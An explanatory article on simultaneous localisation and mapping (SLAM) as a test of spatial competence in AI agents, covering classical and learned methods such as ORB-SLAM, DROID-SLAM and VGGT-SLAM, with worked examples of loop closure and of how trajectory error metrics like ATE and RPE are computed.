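# Simultaneous localisation and mapping as a test of spatial competence in AI agents

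## What is simultaneous localisation and mapping, and why use it to test an AI agent?

Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) is the problem of building a map of an unknown place while working out one's own position in it, using the same sensor data for both. It began in robotics, where solving it would let a robot work in places nobody had surveyed. Durrant-Whyte and Bailey (2006), in *Simultaneous Localization and Mapping*, date its modern form to a 1986 robotics conference in San Francisco, where researchers discussed consistent mapping; the acronym appeared in 1995. People who assess AI systems have since begun using SLAM, or more often part of it, to test whether a system understands space.

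### A robot in an unfamiliar building

Suppose someone switches on a wheeled robot in an office building without giving it a floor plan. Satellite positioning is no help indoors, which is one reason SLAM became popular along with indoor robots, as Cadena, Carlone and colleagues explain in *Past, Present, and Future of Simultaneous Localization And Mapping* (2016). The robot has counters on its wheels and a laser scanner or a camera. It must estimate its *pose*, which is its position and orientation. On a flat floor, a pose consists of two coordinates and a heading. A sequence of poses is a trajectory. The robot has no external coordinate system, so its starting pose serves as the origin and everything else is relative to it.

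The wheel counters provide *odometry*, an estimate of the robot's own movement from step to step. If odometry were perfect, adding up the steps would give every later pose, and the robot would only have to build the map. But wheels slip and floors are uneven, and the small errors add up to what is called *drift*. Errors in heading cause much of it. If a robot's heading estimate is one degree out, then after fifty metres of straight corridor the robot will be almost ninety centimetres to the side of its estimated position. Cadena and colleagues judge wheel odometry unusable after a few metres. Odometry from cameras and inertial sensors is much better, and by 2016 the best of it drifted by less than half a percent of the distance travelled. That can still mean an error of nearly half a metre after a hundred metres, and odometry alone can't stop the error from growing.

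The obvious remedy is to use *landmarks*, which are fixed features of the surroundings that the sensors can recognise again later, such as a door post or the corner of a room. If the robot had a map of the landmarks, it could calculate its pose by measuring its distance and angle to a few of them. But it has to make that map itself, and its sensors measure only where a landmark lies relative to the robot. Each landmark's position on the map is therefore no more accurate than the robot's estimate of its own pose when it took the measurement. *Towards Ubiquitous Mapping and Localization for Dynamic Indoor Environments* (2026) describes this circular dependency as the core of the problem.

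A little notation makes the circle exact. Write *x* for the pose, *m* for the map, *u* for the odometry and *z* for the measurements of landmarks. There are then three different estimation problems:

- Mapping from known poses: find p(*m* | *x*, *z*), the probability of each possible map given the poses and the measurements.
- Localisation in a known map: find p(*x* | *z*, *u*, *m*).
- SLAM: find p(*x*, *m* | *z*, *u*), with both the pose and the map on the unknown side.

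Durrant-Whyte and Bailey explain that estimating the pose and the map separately, then multiplying the results, leads to inconsistent maps. The two estimates are not independent, because every measurement depends on both the pose and the landmark. Stachniss, Leonard and Thrun's handbook chapter *Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2013) distinguishes "online" SLAM, which estimates the map and the current pose, from "full" SLAM, which estimates the map and the whole trajectory.

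The circular problem can be solved because the errors have a common source. If the robot's position estimate is ninety centimetres out when it measures two door posts, both posts go onto the map ninety centimetres out, but the gap between them is still about right. Researchers at first tried to remove these correlations between landmarks, because tracking them all takes a lot of computation. The breakthrough, according to Durrant-Whyte and Bailey, was discovering that the correlations are the critical part of the problem, and that the solution improves as the correlations grow. Durrant-Whyte and Bailey compare the map to a network of springs joining the landmarks. Each new observation stiffens some of the springs, and pushing one landmark moves the others.

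The largest correction comes from *loop closure*, which means recognising a place visited before and using that recognition to correct both the trajectory and the map. Stachniss and colleagues give a small example. As their robot travels, it becomes less certain of its pose and of the position of each new landmark. Then it sees the first landmark again. That landmark's position is relatively certain because the robot measured it before much drift had built up. The new sighting immediately reduces the pose error, and because the landmark errors are correlated, it also corrects the positions of landmarks that are out of view.

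Without loop closure, SLAM reduces to odometry. Cadena and colleagues describe the resulting map as an "infinite corridor". If a robot goes round the same floor five times, the map shows one corridor five times as long, and two offices on either side of a wall may appear far apart. Closing the loops joins the corridor up with itself and reveals the shortcuts. The system can also mistake one place for another, because many office corridors look alike, and a false match merges two places on the map. A map that includes distances gives some protection, because the system can use it to predict roughly where the robot should be and reject a match far from that position.

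### Kinds of map

The map described so far, a list of landmarks with coordinates, is a *landmark map* (or feature-based map). It is compact and works well for localisation, but a robot also needs information about what lies between the landmarks to drive across a room.

An *occupancy grid* divides the floor into cells and gives each cell a probability of being occupied. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues note in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) that small cells take more memory and computation, while large ones blur detail and can misrepresent a narrow passage. *Dense 3D maps* represent space in three dimensions with point clouds, surfaces or small cubes. They suit obstacle avoidance and display but are wasteful, since even an empty room takes many points to describe.

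A *topological map* records places and the connections between them, such as the kitchen adjoining the hall and the hall adjoining the stairs, but leaves out the geometry. Stachniss and colleagues wrote in 2013 that such maps had fallen out of fashion in robotics, despite ample evidence that people often use this information to find their way. The difference matters for testing because a sketch may have every connection right and every distance wrong, so whether it is correct depends on which kind of map the examiner wanted.

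### Why people who assess AI took an interest

To solve the problem, a system has to remember what it can no longer see, combine partial views into one layout and locate itself within it. Few other tasks require all three at once. An examiner can also check the answer against an independent reference, called the *ground truth*, obtained by measuring the building or tracking the robot with a separate, more accurate instrument. The comparison gives an error in centimetres, so nobody has to judge whether an answer sounds sensible.

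Such tests are meant to measure *spatial competence*, which Vira and Harris (2026), in *Spatial Competence Benchmark*, define as "maintaining a consistent internal representation of an environment" and using it to work out discrete structure and plan actions under constraints. SLAM mainly tests the first part of this definition, since a program can produce an excellent map without planning anything with it. Vira and Harris do not use SLAM. Their 22 tasks are puzzles in geometry and planning, such as building a hemispherical shell out of Lego bricks or reshaping terrain so that rain collects in the right places, and programs or simulators check the answers. In two of the three models they tested, the most common failure was an answer whose parts were each plausible but did not fit together, a fault also found in maps built from odometry alone.

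### The spatial item in "A Definition of AGI"

Attempts to measure AI systems as a whole have also included spatial ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. It divides this into ten broad abilities, following a theory of human cognitive abilities, and gives each a weight of 10%. One of the ten is working memory, the capacity to hold and manipulate information in active attention. Four of its ten points are for visual working memory, and one of those four, or 1% of the total score, is for "spatial navigation memory", the ability to represent a sense of location in an environment.

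The main text gives the example of asking whether the refrigerator is to the left or right of someone facing the kitchen window. An appendix pairs a similar question with a video: if someone stands at the refrigerator and looks towards the kitchen window, is the stove to their left, to their right or behind them? The appendix also sets score thresholds for two existing tests: above 80% on VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of indoor spaces, and above 90% on MindCube Tiny, a set of questions about layouts that the system sees from only a few viewpoints.

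GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, scored 57% overall. It received four out of ten points for working memory, including one of the four points for the visual part. Hendrycks and colleagues do not break the visual score down further. Khoja, who also co-authored the definition, and Hiscott report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) that GPT-5 scored 59.7% on MindCube, up from 38.8% for the earlier GPT-4o but still below the human average. If that figure also holds for the Tiny version, GPT-5 fell thirty points short of the bar, and its one visual point must have come from another item.

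The kitchen question requires far less than SLAM. It concerns the relation between two or three objects, and the answer is one word, so a guess is right half the time with two options and a third of the time with three. The system does not have to estimate a trajectory, correct for odometry drift or close a loop. A single frame of the video might show the window, the stove and the refrigerator together, and then the system would not need to combine views. It might even beat chance just by knowing how kitchens are usually laid out. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this kind of problem, and usually treat a high score on a particular dataset as necessary for an ability but not sufficient. They also count spatial navigation memory among the remaining barriers to AGI, although it is worth only one point in their scoring.

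### Three kinds of test

Claims about the mapping ability of AI systems rest on tests of three quite different kinds.

A SLAM program can be tested on a recording. Someone drives a robot or carries a camera through a building, and the program then processes the recorded data and outputs a trajectory and usually a map. An examiner compares these with the ground truth. Roboticists call this *passive* SLAM because the program has no influence on where the sensors go, and the vast majority of SLAM algorithms are of this type. Using a recording keeps the full difficulty of sensor noise, drift and loop closure.

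An *embodied agent* senses from a particular position in a real or simulated place and can move within it. Having to choose where to go makes the agent's task harder, but it also lets the agent seek out useful views. For example, a robot that cannot tell which of two similar corridors it is in may move to a spot from which they look different. Gammelli and colleagues use this example for the related problem of localisation in a known map. Active SLAM, in which the robot explores in order to build an accurate map, tends to give better maps in less time. Designers of embodied agents often make the rest of the problem easier. *Semantic Mapping in Indoor Embodied AI* (2025), a survey, contrasts SLAM with mapping for embodied agents, which often leaves out precise localisation and low-level sensor noise in favour of representations that help with decisions. If a simulator gives the agent its exact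 pose at each step, the agent no longer has to estimate its pose and the map together, and only has to explore and map.

**In some tests, a general-purpose model reports the layout of a place it has seen.** A *general-purpose model* here means a large model trained on text, images and often video, but not built for navigation. It typically receives a video of a walk through a building and then answers questions. In one version, described in *How Far are VLMs from Visual Spatial Intelligence?* (2025), the model picks the best map of the place from several options. Apple's SPACE benchmark, from *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (2024), includes estimating distances and directions to landmarks, sketching a map, retracing a route and finding a shortcut. The test in *Mind over Space* (2026) is closer to practical use. The model has to construct a *cognitive map*, a representation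 of the layout that does not depend on the current viewpoint and can be used to plan new routes. A simulator then checks whether the planned routes can be carried out. The kitchen question belongs with these tests.

A good result in one of these settings is weak evidence of ability in the others. A program that tracks a camera to within a few centimetres cannot answer the question about the refrigerator unless someone adds a component that recognises refrigerators, and a model that answers it correctly may be unable to locate the camera even to within several metres.

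The central question about SLAM as a test is whether a pass shows general spatial understanding or only skill at that task. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* observes that sweeping descriptions of AI often assume that competence in some aspects of cognition is a symptom of broad competence. It contrasts this assumption with a warning from the roboticist Rodney Brooks that people who watch an AI system perform a task immediately estimate its general competence in areas that seem related. The inference is natural enough when we judge people, because someone who can draw the floor plan of an office after one morning there can probably also point towards the exit and direct a visitor to the stairs.

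SLAM programs give good reason for caution in treating an accurate map as evidence of spatial competence. A program may map a whole floor accurately as a cloud of points, but as Cadena and colleagues point out, such a cloud provides no readily usable information about whether the robot is in a room or a corridor. Still, a map with its loops closed contains shortcuts that the robot has never taken, which a memorised route does not, and finding a new way through a building is a good part of what people ordinarily mean by knowing their way around. Whether passing a SLAM test shows spatial competence therefore seems to depend on how the system passed, and on whether the representation it used would also serve for tasks that the test's designer did not have in mind.

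## How does a system solve the problem?

Every reading that goes into a map contains some error, so no SLAM system can work out exactly where it is. It can only look for the most probable answer. For a whole trajectory, the quantity it needs is

p(*x*₁:ₜ, *m* | *z*₁:ₜ, *u*₁:ₜ)

As before, *x* stands for the poses, *m* for the map, *z* for the observations and *u* for the movements that the odometry reported. The subscript 1:*t* denotes a series from step 1 to the present step *t*. The starting pose does not appear because it is the origin.

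This expression covers every possible trajectory paired with every possible map, but it breaks up into small pieces. If all maps are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule makes it proportional to a product with two factors for each step *i*:

p(*x*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ₋₁, *u*ᵢ) × p(*z*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *m*)

The first factor is the motion model, the probability of arriving at pose *x*ᵢ from the previous pose given the odometry reading *u*ᵢ. The second is the sensor model, the probability of making observation *z*ᵢ from that pose in that map. In a classical system, engineers write both models by hand using what they know about wheels, lasers and lenses.

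### Estimating as the data arrive

The oldest practical method keeps one running estimate and revises it with each reading. In *Estimating Uncertain Spatial Relationships in Robotics*, written in the 1980s, Smith, Self and Cheeseman (2013) put the robot's pose and the positions of all the landmarks into a single list, the state. They also kept a covariance matrix, a square table with a row and a column for every number in the state. Its diagonal holds the variance of each estimate, which is its expected squared error. The other entries are covariances, which measure how much two errors vary together. The extended Kalman filter updates the state and the matrix in two alternating steps.

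The *predict* step follows each movement. If the robot reports that it went *a* metres forward and *b* metres sideways and turned by an angle *α*, the filter rotates that movement by the old heading *φ* and adds it to the old position:

- new *x* = *x* + *a* cos *φ* − *b* sin *φ*
- new *y* = *y* + *a* sin *φ* + *b* cos *φ*
- new *φ* = *φ* + *α*

When the robot moves, the variance of its pose grows because the movement error adds to the existing error. The landmarks don't move, so only the robot's row and column in the covariance matrix change.

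The *update* step follows each new sighting of a landmark already on the map. From the current state *s*, the filter computes the reading that the sensor ought to give, h(*s*), and compares it with the actual reading *z*:

- new *s* = *s* + *K* [*z* − h(*s*)]
- new *C* = *C* − *K H C*
- where *K* = *C H*ᵀ (*H C H*ᵀ + *R*)⁻¹

*C* is the covariance matrix, *R* is the variance of the sensor's noise, and *H* gives how much the predicted reading would change if each number in the state changed slightly. *K*, the gain, sets how much of the discrepancy goes into the correction. *K* is close to zero when the sensor is noisy and the map is well established. When the sensor is precise and the map is still uncertain, the filter corrects for almost all of the discrepancy.

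The covariances record the error that landmarks share when the robot measures them from the same uncertain pose. Suppose a robot in a corridor has a position variance of 0.18 square metres and its sensor has a variance of 0.01. Two landmarks measured from there each have a variance of 0.19, the sum of the two, and the 0.18 from the robot's position is the same error in both. Their correlation is therefore 0.18/0.19, or about 0.95. The gain has an entry for every number in the state, and because of the covariances, a single sighting adjusts every estimate that shares the error.

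Smith and colleagues give a small example in which a robot measures one object, drives, measures a second object, and then sees the first one again. The filter then corrects the estimated positions of both the robot and the second object. They assume that the sensor can recognise the first object as the same one. In practice, they note, the robot would probably have to calculate the object's position and compare it with the positions of objects already on the map.

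The filter is exact only for linear relationships, and sines and cosines are not linear. The "extended" version replaces each curve with its tangent at the current estimate, which works while heading errors are small. In simulations with a standard deviation of 5° in the angles, the means and variances were within 1% of the correct values. The approximation is less accurate for larger errors, and because the filter keeps only the latest pose, it cannot redo an early approximation when better information arrives. Mur-Artal, Montiel and Tardós (2015), in *ORB-SLAM*, also object that a filter wastes computation on successive video frames that contain little new information. The covariance matrix can also become too large to handle easily, since a thousand landmarks on a flat floor need about four million entries.

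A Kalman filter represents a single estimate with a bell-shaped uncertainty around it, so it poorly describes a robot that could be in either of two similar corridors. A *particle filter* can represent both possibilities. It keeps perhaps a few hundred guesses, or particles, each with its own trajectory and map. At every step it moves each particle according to the odometry plus a random error, and weights it by how well its map predicts the new observation. Then it copies the better particles and drops the worse ones. Building each particle's map is easy because the filter treats that particle's trajectory as known. But after many rounds of copying, all the remaining particles may descend from one early guess. If that guess was wrong, the filter has no better particle to select at a late loop closure.

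### Adjusting the whole trajectory at once

Graph methods keep the past poses and adjust all of them together. In a *pose graph*, each pose is a node, and each measurement that relates two poses is an edge. An odometry reading links one pose to the next, and a loop closure links two poses that may be far apart in time.

The work divides into two parts. Canh, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Visual Simultaneous Localization and Mapping*, describe a *front end*, which builds the graph from sensor data, and a *back end*, which finds the most probable set of poses. The front end has to match features between images, estimate the movement between them and recognise places. The back end receives no images at all, only the graph and the uncertainty of each edge. It looks for the poses that minimise

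F = Σ *e*ᵢⱼᵀ Ωᵢⱼ *e*ᵢⱼ

The sum runs over all edges. For the edge between poses *i* and *j*, *e*ᵢⱼ is the difference between the displacement the front end measured and the one calculated from the current poses. Ωᵢⱼ is the inverse of that measurement's covariance, so precise measurements count for more. The formula comes from the product of probabilities at the start of this section. If the errors follow normal distributions, taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum of squares, and the most probable trajectory has the smallest sum.

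A robot that drives up a straight corridor and back makes a small enough example to solve by hand. Its odometry reads +5.0, +5.2 and −9.6 metres, each with a variance of 0.09. These readings add up to +0.6, but the front end recognises the starting point and reports that the robot is back where it began, with a variance of 0.03. With the start at zero, the back end minimises

(*x*₁ − 5.0)²/0.09 + (*x*₂ − *x*₁ − 5.2)²/0.09 + (*x*₃ − *x*₂ + 9.6)²/0.09 + *x*₃²/0.03

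The four measurements disagree by 0.6 metres, and the system divides this mismatch among them. The sum is smallest when each measurement's share is proportional to its variance. The variances total 0.30, so the correction to each odometry step is 0.09/0.30 of the mismatch, or 0.18 metres, and the correction to the loop closure is 0.03/0.30, or 0.06 metres. The corrected steps are +4.82, +5.02 and −9.78.

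| Pose | Position from odometry (m) | Position after loop closure (m) | Variance before (m²) | Variance after (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 5.0 | 4.82 | 0.09 | 0.063 |
| *x*₂ | 10.2 | 9.84 | 0.18 | 0.072 |
| *x*₃ | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.027 |

The loop closure reduces the variance of the last pose to a tenth of what it was. Some variance remains because the loop closure is itself a measurement with some error. The least certain pose is now *x*₂, at the far end of the corridor, where the robot is furthest from anything it has recognised.

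Suppose that the robot saw a landmark 2 metres ahead of it at *x*₂ and mapped it at 12.2 metres. Correcting the pose also moves the landmark, to 11.84 metres, although the robot has not observed it again. A Kalman filter that held the landmark in its state would make the same correction. The landmark's covariance with the last pose is 0.18, so its gain is 0.18/0.30, or 0.6, and multiplying this by the mismatch of 0.6 metres gives 0.36 metres. The two methods agree because this example is linear, but they can differ when the route has turns. The back end then has to linearise the problem, solve it, and repeat both steps around the improved answer until the poses stop changing (the Gauss–Newton method). A filter that has discarded its old poses can't do this.

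The same arithmetic can help detect a false loop closure. The standard deviation of the mismatch is the square root of 0.30, or about 0.55 metres, so a gap of 0.6 metres is not unusual. If the front end had wrongly matched another doorway to the starting point and produced a gap of 3 metres, the gap would be more than five standard deviations, and a well-designed system would reject the match. A system that accepted it would change each odometry step by 0.9 metres and distort the map of the whole corridor.

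### ORB-SLAM: a system designed by hand

ORB-SLAM shows how much engineering the front end needs. It uses a single camera to track ORB features, which are corners in the image, each with a 256-bit code describing its surroundings. Mur-Artal and colleagues wanted one kind of feature for every task, so they ruled out several well-known alternatives that took 100 to 300 milliseconds per image, much longer than the 33 milliseconds a video frame lasts.

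Three processes run in parallel. The first tracks the camera by matching features in each frame to points on the map, and selects which frames to keep as *keyframes*. The second extends the map near the camera and refines it by *bundle adjustment*. This is a least-squares problem like the one above, but the unknowns include the 3D points as well as the poses, and each error is the distance in the image between a point's observed position and its predicted position. The third process compares each new keyframe with earlier ones to detect loops. When it finds one, it aligns the two ends, merges the duplicate points and optimises a pose graph.

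The graph would be very dense if it linked every pair of keyframes with points in common, so ORB-SLAM optimises an "Essential Graph" with fewer links. It contains the loop closures, links between keyframes that share at least 100 points, and a tree that connects all the keyframes. Each pose has seven numbers: three for position, three for orientation and one for scale. Scale is included because a single camera can't distinguish a small room nearby from a large one further away, so the scale of the map drifts too.

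Almost nothing in ORB-SLAM is learned. Researchers chose the corner detector, the camera model, the thresholds and the rules for discarding points. Data shaped only some low-level components. For example, the designers used sample images to compile a vocabulary of typical features beforehand, which speeds up the search for loops. If ORB-SLAM maps a building well, its designers deserve the credit for the spatial reasoning.

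### Learning to match images: DROID-SLAM and DPVO

Neural networks first took over the part of the work that is hardest to write down as rules, deciding which pixels in two images show the same thing. In the system of Teed and Deng (2021), in *DROID-SLAM*, each keyframe has a pose and a coarse grid of depths, and a graph links frames that overlap. The system then repeats a cycle:

1. From the current poses and depths, it calculates where each point in one frame should appear in the other.
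2. It measures how similar the two images look around that predicted position.
3. A recurrent network, which carries information over from one round to the next, outputs a correction to the position and a confidence weight.
4. A bundle-adjustment layer finds the change in poses and depths that best fits the corrected positions.

The fourth step minimises a sum of terms of the form *w*(*p*\* − *p*)², where *p*\* is the position that the network proposes, *p* is the position that the poses and depths imply, and *w* is the weight. This is the same calculation as in the corridor, except that the network supplies the weight for each pixel, whereas somebody had to supply the corridor's variances of 0.09 and 0.03. The network can therefore give very little weight to a point on a passing car.

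Teed and Deng had the network predict corrections in the image rather than poses or depths, and left the geometry to the layer, whose camera model and equations they wrote themselves. They could still train the network on the final result because the layer is differentiable, so an error in the poses can pass back through it to adjust the network. All the training video was synthetic and came in seven-frame clips from a single camera, but the trained system also runs on stereo and depth cameras. For a depth camera, Teed and Deng add one term to the objective function and leave the network unchanged. This suggests that the layer does handle the geometry and that the network has not absorbed the geometry of one particular camera.

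*Deep Patch Visual Odometry* (Teed, Lipson and Deng, 2022) showed that the matching does not need to cover the whole image. Its system, DPVO, follows a sparse set of small patches and uses a third of DROID-SLAM's memory. It divides the work as DROID-SLAM does. The network predicts where each patch should appear in other frames, and bundle adjustment works out the poses and patch depths. But DPVO only provides odometry. It discards frames once they leave a sliding window, so it has nothing to compare a revisited place with. *Deep Patch Visual SLAM* (2024) added two mechanisms for closing loops, which designers also had to build. *DROID-SLAM in the Wild* (2026) still builds on DROID-SLAM, and *MetricTrail* (2026) builds on DPVO.

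### Learning to predict the geometry itself

The next family of networks, DUSt3R and its successor MASt3R, learned from collections of 3D data what DROID-SLAM obtains from a hand-written layer. They take two photographs and output a 3D point for every pixel of both, all in the first camera's coordinate frame. They do this in a single pass, without solving any equations for the particular scene, and the user doesn't have to supply the camera's *calibration*, such as its focal length. Lining up the two sets of points gives the relative pose of the two cameras.

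Mapping a building requires combining predictions from many pairs of photographs, and these predictions do not quite agree. *MASt3R-SLAM* (Murai, Dexheimer and Davison, 2024) describes a complete system, built around MASt3R, that reconciles them. It matches each new frame to the last keyframe, averages successive predictions of the same surface, searches for loops using MASt3R's own image features, and optimises a graph of keyframes. Because depth was the least consistent part of the predictions, the system mainly compares the directions in which points lie and gives their distances only a small weight. It assumes almost nothing about the camera except that all light rays pass through one centre, but its designers still had to specify the graph and the optimiser.

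VGGT, the Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer, predicts camera poses, depths and calibration for many images at once. On a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, it can process only about 60 frames together. *VGGT-SLAM* (Maggio, Lim and Carlone, 2025) extends it to long videos without further training. It cuts the video into short stretches that each share one frame with the next, and uses VGGT to build a *submap* of each stretch. The shared frame's pixels appear in both submaps, so the two can be aligned without searching for matching points.

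Rotating, shifting and rescaling one submap to fit another takes seven numbers, but Maggio and colleagues found that this sometimes fails. The reason, which geometers worked out long before neural networks, is that images from uncalibrated cameras determine a scene only up to a distortion with fifteen degrees of freedom, which can also stretch, shear and change the perspective. Removing the distortion requires outside knowledge, for instance that certain lines in the scene are parallel or perpendicular. VGGT can supply such knowledge from what it learned about scenes in training. When what it learned is unreliable, the submap comes out warped, and Maggio and colleagues estimate all fifteen numbers to correct it.

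Their back end gives every edge of the graph the same weight, which makes it cruder than the network in this respect. In the corridor example, equal weights would split the 0.6 metres into four shares of 0.15, and the robot would finish 15 centimetres from its start instead of 6, even though the loop closure was its best measurement.

The fifteen-number alignment also drifted quickly between loop closures, and it has no unique solution when the camera sees only a flat wall or floor. *VGGT-SLAM 2.0* (Maggio and Carlone, 2026) replaced it by using the fact that the shared frame is one photograph from one camera, so its position, orientation and calibration must be the same in both submaps. Only the scale remains to be estimated from the 3D points. The system also makes every keyframe a node, so a loop closure can correct errors within submaps as well as between them.

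Loop closure in VGGT-SLAM 2.0 is partly built in and partly learned. A separate network proposes earlier frames that look similar, and in an office with many identical cubicles it sometimes proposes the wrong one with high confidence. Maggio and Carlone inspected VGGT's internal layers and found that layer 22 responds strongly where two images show the same spot, even on a plain white wall. They turned this response into a score for rejecting false matches. The trained network already had this ability, but the researchers had to find it and decide how to use it. *V3DSAM* (2026) instead checks loops by combining the predicted 3D geometry with independent semantic observations, and it avoids relying on features specific to one network.

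Much other work from 2026 concerns how the predictions should enter the back end. In *VGGT-SLAM++*, Mandal, Kumar and colleagues turn submaps into height maps seen from above, use these to find overlapping submaps, and optimise the overlapping group often, without waiting for a large loop. They also give each edge its own uncertainty. *Scale Anchoring via Implicit Semantics and Sequence-Consistent Loop Closure for VGGT-Based SLAM* (2026) adds scale constraints, which it obtains by jointly reconstructing matching frames from different parts of the video.

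Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *F2SLAM*, return to a single bundle adjustment of the DROID-SLAM kind and add the geometric network's predictions as measurements. For selected pairs of frames, the network predicts where each pixel should reappear. The system discards predictions that conflict too much with the current map and averages the rest with the ordinary matches. Indoors, the predictions carry on average a quarter of the weight of the ordinary matches, or a fifth of the total, so if the two disagree by 3 pixels, the combined position shifts about 0.6 pixels from the ordinary match. Xu and colleagues set the one-quarter ratio by hand and reduce it to one-sixteenth for outdoor driving.

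These hybrids complicate the use of SLAM as a test of AI, because it is hard to tell how much of a good map is due to the network and how much to the code people wrote around it. The network can recover the shape of a room from a few uncalibrated photographs. But keeping hundreds of such views consistent with one another is close to what *spatial competence* means, and hand-written least-squares and graph-building code does most of that. One way to measure a component's contribution is to remove it and run the system again. When Teed and Deng ran DROID-SLAM as odometry only, its average error on a set of drone recordings was 18.6 centimetres, against 2.2 for the full system. Loop closure more than halved MASt3R-SLAM's error on a set of handheld indoor recordings.

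A few systems have no back end. Spann3R, a descendant of DUSt3R, predicts points in one global coordinate frame and uses a learned memory to keep them consistent. The memory is limited, which can lead to drift in larger scenes. When Murai and colleagues tested Spann3R on recordings of small indoor scenes, its reconstruction error rose from 5.8 centimetres with every twentieth image to 8.4 centimetres with every second image.

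## How is a run scored, and what does the score leave out?

Errors in centimetres, like those just given for DROID-SLAM and Spann3R, depend on several choices that an examiner makes before measuring anything. Different choices can give the same run very different scores. One choice is what to compare, and most published scores use only the trajectory and ignore the map. Sturm, Engelhard and colleagues (2012) explain in *A Benchmark for the Evaluation of RGB-D SLAM Systems* that accurate reference maps are difficult to obtain, whereas a motion-capture system can track a moving camera to within a centimetre.

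### Lining up two trajectories

The examiner starts with two lists of poses, one from the SLAM system and one from the reference instrument, and must match their entries. The two instruments usually have different clocks and sampling rates. Sturm and colleagues found that their motion-capture poses ran about 20 milliseconds ahead of the camera images, and corrected for it. Ignoring the delay would have added an error of less than a centimetre for a camera carried at 0.4 metres per second, but it would add 40 centimetres for a racing drone flying at 20 metres per second.

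Most evaluation tools pair each estimated pose with the reference pose nearest in time. In *Rethinking Trajectory Evaluation for SLAM*, Zhang and Scaramuzza (2019) accept this pairing only if the reference poses are close together. They propose treating the reference as a continuous curve that becomes less certain further from a measurement.

The two trajectories also use different coordinate systems. The robot's estimate is measured from its starting pose, while the reference instrument's origin is wherever the engineers put it, so subtracting one position from the other would not measure the robot's error. The examiner therefore *aligns* the trajectories by moving the whole estimated trajectory to where it best fits the true one. *Rigid alignment* can shift and rotate the estimate, and *similarity alignment* can also rescale it.

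Write *q*ᵢ for the true position at step *i* and *p*ᵢ for the estimated position. The *absolute trajectory error* (ATE), which some papers call absolute pose error (APE), is the root-mean-square distance that remains after the best alignment:

ATE = min √[ (1/*n*) Σ |*q*ᵢ − (*s R p*ᵢ + *t*)|² ]

Here *R* is a rotation, *t* a shift and *s* a scale factor, and the minimum is over all three. Rigid alignment fixes *s* at 1. The best values have an exact solution, which Lee and Civera (2022), in *What's Wrong with the Absolute Trajectory Error?*, set out in four steps:

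1. Subtract each trajectory's average position from all its points, giving *q*′ᵢ and *p*′ᵢ.
2. Find the rotation *R* that best turns the *p*′ᵢ onto the *q*′ᵢ. A standard matrix factorisation, the singular value decomposition, gives it directly.
3. For similarity alignment, set *s* = Σ *q*′ᵢ · *R p*′ᵢ / Σ *p*′ᵢ · *p*′ᵢ.
4. Choose the shift *t* that brings the two average positions together.

The alignment should correct only for what the sensors cannot measure, and *A Tutorial on Quantitative Trajectory Evaluation for Visual(-Inertial) Odometry* (Zhang and Scaramuzza, 2018) bases the choice on the type of sensor. A stereo camera has a known distance between its lenses, which fixes the scale, so its trajectory needs rigid alignment. A single camera cannot measure scale, so its trajectory needs similarity alignment. Adding an inertial sensor to a camera makes both scale and the direction of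 gravity measurable, so the alignment should only shift the trajectory and rotate it about the vertical.

### Errors over short stretches

ATE measures how well the whole trajectory fits. The *relative pose error* (RPE) measures the error in movement over short, fixed stretches. Write *P*ᵢ and *Q*ᵢ for the estimated and true poses, now including orientation. The estimated movement over the next Δ steps, as seen from pose *i*, is *P*ᵢ⁻¹*P*ᵢ₊Δ. Undoing the true movement leaves the error:

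*E*ᵢ = (*Q*ᵢ⁻¹ *Q*ᵢ₊Δ)⁻¹ (*P*ᵢ⁻¹ *P*ᵢ₊Δ)

The RPE is the root-mean-square length of the translation in *E*ᵢ over all starting points *i*. It needs no alignment, because a movement measured relative to its starting pose is the same in every coordinate system. In video at 30 frames per second, Δ = 1 gives the drift per frame and Δ = 30 the drift per second.

KITTI, a benchmark recorded from a car, measures error over stretches of fixed length instead of fixed duration. Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun (2012), in *Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?*, average translation and rotation errors separately to show which kind of mistake a system makes. The current evaluation, described in KITTI's *Visual Odometry / SLAM Evaluation 2012* (2012), uses every stretch of 100, 200 and so on up to 800 metres, and reports the average translation error as a percentage of the length and the average rotation error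 in degrees per metre. A translation error of 1% means one metre after 100 metres, or eight after 800. The original rules included stretches as short as 5 metres, but the organisers dropped those in October 2013 because the satellite-based reference was too inaccurate over such short distances and had biased the results.

### Two worked examples

Suppose a camera moves in a straight line through true positions of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres, and the system estimates 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 metres. The true positions average 2 metres and the estimates average 1, so rigid alignment shifts the estimates forward by 1 metre, to 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. The remaining errors are 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 metre. Their squares average 0.5, so the ATE is √0.5, or about 0.71 metres. In similarity alignment, the third step gives *s* = 5/2.5 = 2. Doubling the estimates makes them match the true positions, so the ATE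 is zero even though every distance the system reported was half its true length.

An error of zero is a fair score for a single camera, because it got the shape of the path right, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to use the trajectory for driving. If the trajectory put a charger 2 metres away when it was really 4 metres away, a robot that measured 2 metres with its wheels would stop halfway there.

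In the second example, a robot drives 100 metres in a straight line. Its heading estimate is off by 1° from just after the start, and everything else is perfect. The estimated end point is therefore 100 × sin 1°, or 1.75 metres, to one side of the true one. But the estimated path is still a straight line of the right length, so rigid alignment rotates it by 1° onto the true path and the ATE is zero.

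If the same error occurs at 50 metres instead, the end point is off by only 50 × sin 1°, or 0.87 metres. But the estimated path now has a bend, which no rotation can straighten. The best alignment turns the path by half a degree, leaving its middle 22 centimetres to one side of the true line and its ends 22 centimetres to the other. With evenly spaced poses, the ATE is about 13 centimetres.

| Run | End-point error, starts matched | The same, as % of distance | ATE, rigid | ATE, similarity |
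|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every distance halved | 2.00 m | 50% | 0.71 m | 0 |
| 1° heading error at the start | 1.75 m | 1.75% | 0 | 0 |
| 1° heading error at 50 m | 0.87 m | 0.87% | 0.13 m | 0.13 m |

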